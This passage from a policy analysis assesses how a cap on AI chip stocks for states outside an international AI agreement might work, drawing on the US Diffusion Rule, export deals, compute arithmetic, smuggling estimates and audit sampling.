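A middle-tier country with just one approved national company could have reached about 370,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, more than seven times the national cap, not counting small orders or American data centres. Thirty unrelated buyers placing small orders of 1,700 chips each would have matched the national cap in one year. To stop companies from splitting orders, the rule counted all purchases under the ultimate parent company, but the Carnegie Endowment still expected some to set up shell organisations.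 It proposed lowering the small-order exemption to about 300 H100-equivalents.

The framework mainly restricted who could hold large stocks. Approved companies had to guard their data centres around the clock, report their chips twice a year and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. They also needed permission to train closed models in countries outside the top tier if the models were above a size that none had reached by January 2025. A middle-tier country could have had a large computing industry, but companies accountable to the US government would have controlled most of it.

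An agreement that copied this approach would be easier for civilian users to accept than a flat ban. But the American rule's limits did not cover all the chips a country could use. The rule counted chips mainly by where they were located and where their owner was headquartered, and it allowed customers elsewhere to rent approved companies' chips to run models.

### Why the United States withdrew the rule

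Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

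Industry had fought the rule from the start, with Nvidia and Oracle lobbying hardest. Oracle called it the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the opposition was partly self-interested, since the companies would have lost sales. They also argued that middle-tier countries would avoid the paperwork by buying from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and that the United States would lose the market and its influence.

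Biden administration officials had considered this danger and thought it remote. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and China was smuggling and stockpiling foreign chips because it could not meet its own demand. This reasoning was good enough for a rule that ran to 2027, but it weakens as Chinese production grows, so a treaty intended to last for decades could not rely on it.

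The diplomatic complaint was harder to answer. Almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle tier, along with India, Israel and Switzerland. Most would never have come near the limit of 50,000 chips. The Carnegie Endowment considered that enough for much commercial use in most countries, though it expected India to reach the limit quickly. But a small country can resent being placed in a second class even if the limit never affects it, and Belfield expects similar resentment from states left outside an AI agreement.

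Supporters of the framework included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump. A House committee on China also urged the administration to proceed. The main practical argument for the framework was that it replaced slow case-by-case bargaining, like G42's, with standard terms that any company could read in advance. Defenders also expected it to limit smuggling, because smugglers would move to other countries if the United States controlled sales only to those where they were already active.

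BIS told its staff not to enforce the framework but left it in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the framework was therefore still legally in effect, and exporters had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never been enforced.

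The framework is useful as a draft, but it offers no evidence on whether officials could have kept an accurate count, whether buyers would have evaded the limits, or whether governments would have signed arrangements to double their limits. Its withdrawal shows a weakness in any cap that depends on one country. Foreign governments had known the American terms for four months when a new administration abandoned them, and a government that had changed its laws to qualify would have received nothing in return.

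### Deals with the Gulf states

The week BIS announced the repeal, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced large AI projects there. The UAE and the United States agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Press reports described a preliminary understanding under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, state-owned Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

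Actual approvals came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded 70,000 H100-equivalents. That was more than the Diffusion Framework's basic limit for a whole country, but well below what the framework would eventually have let an approved national company hold.

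Before the repeal, the Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington negotiated country by country, it might trade chips for unrelated concessions, or lack the staff to handle dozens of agreements and thousands of licences. The first large authorisations came six months after the announcements, which is consistent with a staff shortage. For an AI agreement, the greater problem is that a rich non-member might get better terms by bargaining separately with the United States than by accepting the common rules.

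The administration considered a more general system in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported draft regulations that would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have had a simpler review, according to the market research firm TrendForce. If one company owned more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the report. In April it invited companies to submit proposals for the American AI Exports Program, which promotes foreign sales.

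### Selling some chips to China

Policy on sales to China changed even faster. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Nvidia then agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

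The January 2026 rule that opened H200 sales to case-by-case review went further, since that chip is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and that shipments to China from third countries still faced a presumption of denial. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff. For each product, a seller could send China at most half as much computing power as it had shipped to American customers. This limit tied the flow of chips to American sales and ignored China's existing stock, so China's allowance would have grown whenever American demand did.

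Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. American reluctance does not seem to have been the main reason for the low exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, describes Kessler pressing staff to approve the sales faster.

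The Chinese government required its own import licences. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. At that limit, one Chinese company could have bought twice as many H100-equivalents as the Diffusion Framework had allotted to a middle-tier country.

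On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The announcement came a week after Jensen Huang, who had championed the sales, stepped down as chief executive, and a day after the government issued new export rules.

This episode suggests that access to chips may be a weaker inducement than some expect. China had the most to gain, but when the United States offered it H200s, its government let in only a few. However, the H200 was already a generation old, and American policy had changed so often that Chinese companies had good reason not to plan around it. China might have responded differently to an offer of the newest chips backed by a treaty.

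### American rules and the defence bill in December 2026

The new export rules took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and adds a licence requirement for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

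The United States again controls chip exports to selected countries, with no numerical limit on any nation's stock. In 2025, Carnegie Endowment suggested that controls on South-East Asia might push smuggling towards Latin America. The list of controlled countries has since grown to include Brazil, which is consistent with that prediction, although the listing reflects officials' judgement of risk and doesn't measure how many chips smugglers have moved. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. Members of an AI agreement might want a similar penalty for states that resell chips.

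Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking where chips are, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking machines.

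Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The House's version of the bill included all three by 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

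A statutory ban would be harder to reverse than the Diffusion Framework, which the administration disabled with an instruction to its staff. Foreign governments could plan around the ban with more confidence. But 18 months is short compared with the years a state needs to build a chip industry or negotiate a treaty.

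## How many chips are too many, and how long would a cap hold?

None of the four designs gives a number for an accumulation cap. Members could work one out by choosing the largest training run they would tolerate outside the agreement and calculating the chips it takes:

number of chips = FLOP in the run ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training).

How many chips are too many depends on how long a non-member will wait for a training run to finish and how well it uses its chips. A fixed cap also becomes too loose over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations.

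### From a training limit to a number of chips

Scher and colleagues calculate how long training runs would take on 16 H100s, the smallest cluster that members would have to place in a monitored facility. They assume that each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cluster performs about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day. It would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft agreement starts to require approval and monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which it prohibits training. Fifty thousand H100s would pass the 10^24 threshold in less than six hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days.

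On the same assumptions, these are the H100s that a run needs if it must finish in a given time:

| Size of training run | 30 days | 100 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | 120 | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 1,200 | 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 390,000 | 120,000 | 32,000 |

A state with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a limit. If a developer fixes its methods when a run begins, and methods improve threefold a year, a run of about 11 months produces the best model the developer can have by a given date. (The useful computing in a run of T years is proportional to T × 3^–T, which peaks at T = 0.91.) A longer run would have to start with older methods, and the extra computing would not make up for them. The last column is therefore close to the smallest stock that makes sense for each size.

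MIRI assumes a non-member would get more than three times as much computation per second from each chip as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. Scher and colleagues put that run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip delivered about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need 11 weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. Members would still be wise to use MIRI's faster figure when setting a cap, since a non-member's engineers could improve on DeepSeek's rate.

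MIRI chose a limit of 16 chips partly for practical reasons. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to police. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The 16-chip limit applies to each cluster, not to a country's total. A country with 3,125 separate clusters of that size would own 50,000 H100s. Only members would promise not to network such clusters into larger ones or rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring, so a cap on non-members has to apply to their whole stock.

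A non-member could also skip most of the training by starting from a published model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Post-training, which is further training of a finished model, can add abilities with a fraction of the original compute. The MIRI draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training older models. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 72 days, and a government or a small company could easily wait that long.

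### What the leading models of 2026 needed

Whether 50,000 chips is a lot depends on what developers can do with 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies usually keep such figures secret. The total includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A state with 50,000 H100s and Anthropic's skills could have trained any of these models in about three weeks. With 12,000 H100s, it would have needed about three months.

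The biggest models take more compute. The highest estimate published by Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That much training would take 50,000 H100s seven months at MIRI's assumed speed and about two years at DeepSeek's. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest. Kaplan's "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

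A cap of 50,000 would therefore have kept a non-member from quickly matching the largest training runs, but not from training models close to the best. To make a run of 10^26 FLOP take a full year, members would have to cap the stock at about 3,200 H100-equivalents. The Diffusion Framework let a single company order about half that many each year without a licence. Members would have to choose between a cap that leaves room for ordinary commercial use and one that prevents a state from training a model like those of 2026.

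Regulators face the same difficulty with thresholds for single training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss some strong models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. A cap based on that figure and a 100-day training run would be about 1,200 chips.

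### Skills, data and experiments

A non-member needs more than chips. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a newcomer would probably use more operations for the same result. The leading companies do not publish their best methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this kind of research, and most non-members would have few of them. A state would also have to collect and clean its training data. It could generate some by questioning a stronger model, if it had access to one.

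Experiments also use chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 did not go into the final training runs of released models. Researchers test methods on smaller models, and many trials fail. If a state with 50,000 H100s used two-thirds of them for experiments and serving its users, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten weeks instead of three. The cap would also slow the state's search for better methods.

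These obstacles are greatest for states without an AI industry. China has the staff, the data and companies that have trained models near the frontier, so the number of chips is closer to being the main limit there. For a country such as Saudi Arabia, a looser cap might work as well, as long as few experienced researchers moved there. But a cap that relied on the lack of researchers would fail quickly if a well-funded company relocated with its staff and methods. Belfield fears that developers might move to "compute havens" in this way.

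### Running many copies of a model

A state that had already trained, downloaded or stolen a capable model would need chips only to run it, and larger models need more chips. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion of their parameters (the internal numbers set by training) to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The guess implies about 3.6 trillion parameters in total, which would fill 3.6 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading one such model would take about 45 H100s. It would not fit on a cluster below MIRI's 16-chip limit.

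Once loaded, the model could work on many tasks at once. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter in use, or 9 × 10^11 FLOP here. A chip running at a fifth of its peak speed would produce about 440 tokens per second. If each AI agent needed 50 tokens per second, one chip could run about nine agents around the clock, and 50,000 chips could run more than 400,000. This estimate could be several times too high, since long tasks use a lot of memory and slow the chips down. Even a tenth of that number would be 40,000 agents, enough for a very large research or hacking operation.

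A cap designed to prevent training would therefore still let a non-member run an existing model on a large scale. Scher and colleagues accept this limitation. They want governments to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because once such a model exists, members would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that counting in H100-equivalents understates how much newer chips have improved at running agents. A non-member that swapped old chips for new ones of the same total speed could therefore run more agents without exceeding its cap. Members could prevent this by setting a separate limit on memory, or by counting each chip by whichever use it does better.

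### Do chips keep long enough to stockpile?

Belfield argues that state-of-the-art chips are "hard to stockpile" because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. A company must keep buying to stay competitive, so members could exert pressure by stopping sales. The argument combines a chip's physical life with its commercial value, and the evidence on each supports a different conclusion.

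Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty memory over 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, a stock would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years and over 60% after five. Actual losses were probably smaller, since technicians can often return a faulty chip to service. A non-member could also buy spares in advance.

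Company accounts suggest a similar lifespan. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI technology was advancing quickly. These are the companies' own estimates, and assuming a longer life raises their reported profits. But the estimates reflect how long a server is worth running in a competitive market, so a government that cared less about cost could run the same machine for longer.

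Prices partly support Belfield. An H100 rented for about $8 an hour in 2023 and for $2 to $3 at many cloud companies in 2025. But some of that fall came from the end of a shortage rather than ageing. MIRI's price for a set of 16 implies that buyers were still paying about $31,000 per H100 in 2025, three years after the chip came out. Sevilla also found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which gives owners a reason to keep old chips working.

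Belfield's claim therefore holds for a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but not for a state that wants a fixed amount of computing power. An H100 bought in 2023 will perform as many operations per second in 2029 as it did when new, if it still works and the owner can pay for the electricity. A government that wanted a large stock for a secret project, or as insurance against exclusion, could buy chips that would remain reasonably useful for several years.

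### The rush before a cut-off date

A state that expects to lose access has reason to buy early, as Chinese factories did with ASML's machines in 2023. Chinese internet companies did the same with chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth from Nvidia. Only about $1 billion worth was due for delivery that year, and in October new American rules restricted the A800, the main chip they were buying, before the rest could arrive. Manufacturers' waiting lists therefore limit hoarding, at least when the exporting government acts within a few months.

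The limit would not protect a small cap for long. Broadcom alone shipped 50,000 H100-equivalents roughly every two days in the third quarter of 2026, based on You's estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. To exceed the cap before it began, a rich government would only need to outbid a few other customers or find one willing to resell.

How much a state would gain by hoarding chips before a cut-off depends on how fast everyone else's stock grows. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a state that doubles its stock just before the cut-off postpones its relative decline by about nine months. A tenfold increase postpones it by about two and a half years.

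Under Belfield's plan, members would withhold chips only in the last phase, so a state that disliked the plan would have plenty of warning and could buy chips legally until then. The registry would show members what it had bought. Members could reduce the incentive to buy early by announcing that chips bought after a certain past date would count towards the future cap. The Diffusion Framework would have given a full allowance even to a country that had bought heavily in 2024. A cap on total stock would count those earlier purchases, but if a state were already above the cap, members could only refuse further sales and couldn't recover the surplus.

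### A shrinking share that can do more and more

Suppose the cut-off has passed and a non-member can neither buy chips nor make them. Its stock stays the same while the world's grows. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is the growth of new sales. The total stock will grow at the same rate only if that pace lasts, but recent measurements are close to it: Li's 2.6-fold for the latest year, and an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. After three years at 2.5-fold growth, the non-member would keep

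1 ÷ 2.5^3 ≈ 6%

of its original share of the world's compute. At 3.3-fold growth it would keep 3%.

Growth may also slow. It was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of further deceleration since 2024, though these are not statistically significant. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the non-member would still have 30% of its original share after three years. The agreement itself could cause this. If the Executive Council in MIRI's draft used its power to limit chip production, the members' stocks would hardly grow relative to a non-member's.

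Meanwhile the same chips would become more useful through algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. MIRI uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed fall threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a frozen stock could do work that once needed 3^3 = 27 times as many chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, which would make the factor about 6^3 = 216.

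| Years since sales stopped | Share of world compute kept, at 2.6-fold growth | Gain from better methods, at threefold a year | Gain from better methods, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 15% | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 6% | 27 times | 216 times |

A model that takes 50,000 H100s 23 days to train today would take about 1,900 of them the same time in three years if training efficiency tripled each year, and about 230 if it grew sixfold each year. At either rate, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one within those three years to prevent the capabilities it prevents today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

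### Is algorithmic progress speeding up?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that threefold may now be too low, but it does not give a reliable new rate. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

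That does not mean algorithms improve seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more chips or more data. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation: OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within months. That would make the sharp drop a one-time catch-up. Kaplan's account of Anthropic is stronger evidence of fast progress. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithms, and Anthropic's models kept improving even though most used less than 10^26 FLOP.

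Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the 2024 estimate that MIRI cites. That equals almost two years of progress at the average rate. A similar discovery could make a cap obsolete before members had time to agree on a lower one.

New methods may help small chip stocks less than large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In a made-up example from the essay, one technique cuts the compute needed for training by 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A state limited to a few dozen chips might therefore see much less than a 27-fold gain in three years.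 This is little reassurance about a cap of 50,000 chips, which permits runs of 10^26 FLOP, the scale at which leading companies develop and test their methods.

The gains also have to reach the non-member. It can use members' methods if they publish them, but otherwise it must find its own with limited chips for experiments. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A that would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that members monitored every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's figures weaken that assumption, because clusters small enough to escape monitoring may come closer to being able to use the advances than the plan assumed.

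### Keeping outsiders behind, or below a danger level

A fixed cap can keep a non-member behind the leading members, though by less than its shrinking share of the world's compute suggests. With the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year and methods improving threefold, the members' effective compute grows 2.6 × 3 = 7.8-fold. If a non-member receives every new method immediately but its chips stay the same, its effective compute grows threefold, and it falls about five and a half months further behind each year. If methods improve sixfold a year, it falls about four months further behind each year. A non-member that did not receive the new methods would fall behind much faster, so members who cared about their lead would gain a lot by protecting their research.

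Holding a non-member below a fixed level of danger is harder. Suppose a model that could cause a catastrophe would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, about ten times the highest estimate for any existing model. The true figure is unknown. A stock of 50,000 H100s performs 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, 23 times too few. If methods improve threefold a year, the stock becomes sufficient after log 23 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.9 years. The same sum for smaller stocks gives:

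| Non-member's stock | Years until it suffices, methods improving threefold a year | Years until it suffices, methods improving sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 H100s | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 500 H100s | 7.1 | 4.3 |

A cap ten times stricter would hold for about two years longer at the slower rate and 15 months longer at the faster one. To keep the danger constant, the cap would have to shrink by two-thirds or more every year. Refusing new sales can't shrink a stock that fast, because even by the high estimate, chip failures remove less than a tenth of it each year. Members would have to take chips away from the non-member or stop better methods from reaching it.

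MIRI's draft would ban the research that produces the methods, which would work only if most of the people able to do it lived in member states. Scher and colleagues also insist that members track down existing chips, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small fraction of a large world stock could be too many. For their purpose, a cap on non-members delays the danger by a few years, and the other measures have to succeed in that time.

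A fixed cap suits Belfield's purpose better. He wants to stop a compute haven from competing with regulated developers, and a haven that falls further behind every year attracts fewer of them. He too assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on using more computing power, and concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" after large improvements in algorithms. After such improvements, a non-member under a fixed cap would still lose market share and prestige, but the cap would no longer prevent it from training a model as dangerous as those the members had decided to regulate a few years earlier.

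## Can chips and rented computing be kept from non-members?

An accumulation cap limits a non-member only if it cannot get chips by another route. American controls on China have tested this on a large scale since 2022. By the best estimates, smugglers have brought several hundred thousand controlled chips into China. Chinese companies have also rented controlled chips in data centres abroad, which American export law did not stop until November 2026.

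### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers rely on court cases, press reports and advertisements. In a CNAS study (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States bars from China. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. That implies roughly 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024, though they considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Also using press reports and a probabilistic model, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

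Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated both the number of chips that left and the number that Chinese middlemen sold. The two estimates should roughly agree.

The first estimate starts from a list of alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that computing power:

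- American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest at least half of the total did.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 would equal 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

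Most other cases are far smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, the company Hao Global moved 1,776 H100s.

The list omits undiscovered smuggling, so Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate. It uses a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, for example, a detection rate of 80% would imply a true total of about 190,000, while a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI's median estimate with this method is 530,000.

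For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. The median was 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because indictments include specific quantities.

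The totals from the two sides are fairly close, but the seller figures come largely from CNAS. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the analyst Aqib Zakaria also started from CNAS's work, so the similar totals are weaker confirmation than they seem. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion going to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

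### Small for the market, large for a cap

Smuggling on this scale has not undone the American controls. The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. Broadcom shipped as much in about a month of the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's figures. Licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule on H200s could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, though China received few of them.

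Smuggled chips matter much more within China, making up about a third of its AI compute in the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range. They have three times the computing power of all the H20s that China legally imported before the 2025 ban (about 220,000 H100-equivalents).

The median estimate of smuggled chips is 13 times the Diffusion Framework's national limit of about 50,000 H100s, and even the low end is nearly six times that limit. A stricter cap would be even easier to break. Hao Global's shipments alone would exceed a cap of 1,200 chips, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. At double the 2025 price of about $31,000, a state could buy 1,200 H100s for about $75 million.

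A smaller non-member may be able to get fewer chips than China has. China has many buyers and dozens of competing dealers, and selling the controlled chips is legal there. A country without such a market would need to build a smuggling network, and one big purchase by a government is easier to notice than hundreds of commercial ones. The United States also had few ways to track chips once they were sold, and an agreement could set stricter tracking rules from the start.

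### Records of where chips go

Belfield's plan begins with a chip registry, and Scher and colleagues include one in their treaty. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to list every AI chip in clusters above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where available, and they would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Governments could set up a registry with existing technology, since it requires mostly paperwork and inspectors.

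*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a chain of custody for American exports. The government would certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. Digital shipping documents would replace ones that are easier to forge. CSIS expects evasion to be more common than officials suspect because smugglers combine several methods, each of which may look harmless to the official who sees it.

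Even good records contain only what people have reported. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an account from The Information of smugglers who deceived inspectors by tampering with serial numbers. Epoch AI's list also includes an order of about 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. A registry therefore needs repeat inspections at short notice and, ideally, chips that can prove their own identity.

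### How many chips an audit has to check

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose the owner of a data centre with 10,000 registered chips has secretly sold 100 of them, or 1%. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks miss the sale is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching it. In a large data centre, this chance depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number.

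| Share of chips missing | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If Megaspeed really lacked 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, ten random checks across all its sites would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one chip missing. This supports Belfield's view that sampling can expose the large diversions that matter most.

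Small leaks from a large world stock take more work to detect. About 3,200 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, would be 0.016% of a stock of 20 million. Inspectors would need to check roughly 19,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing. An international agency could afford that, but if owners had lost track of 1% of their chips through careless records, the audit would find about 190 of those and perhaps three smuggled ones. Owners could also claim that missing chips had broken, because a large data centre may replace several percent of its chips in a year. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

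An audit can also test how chips are used. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The test does not reveal the content of the chip's work to the auditor.

These checks mainly deter sellers, who risk losing their own supply, and show members where their controls are failing. They do not recover missing chips, and a non-member may have been using a chip for months before an inspector finds that it is gone.

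### Checking location by signal delay

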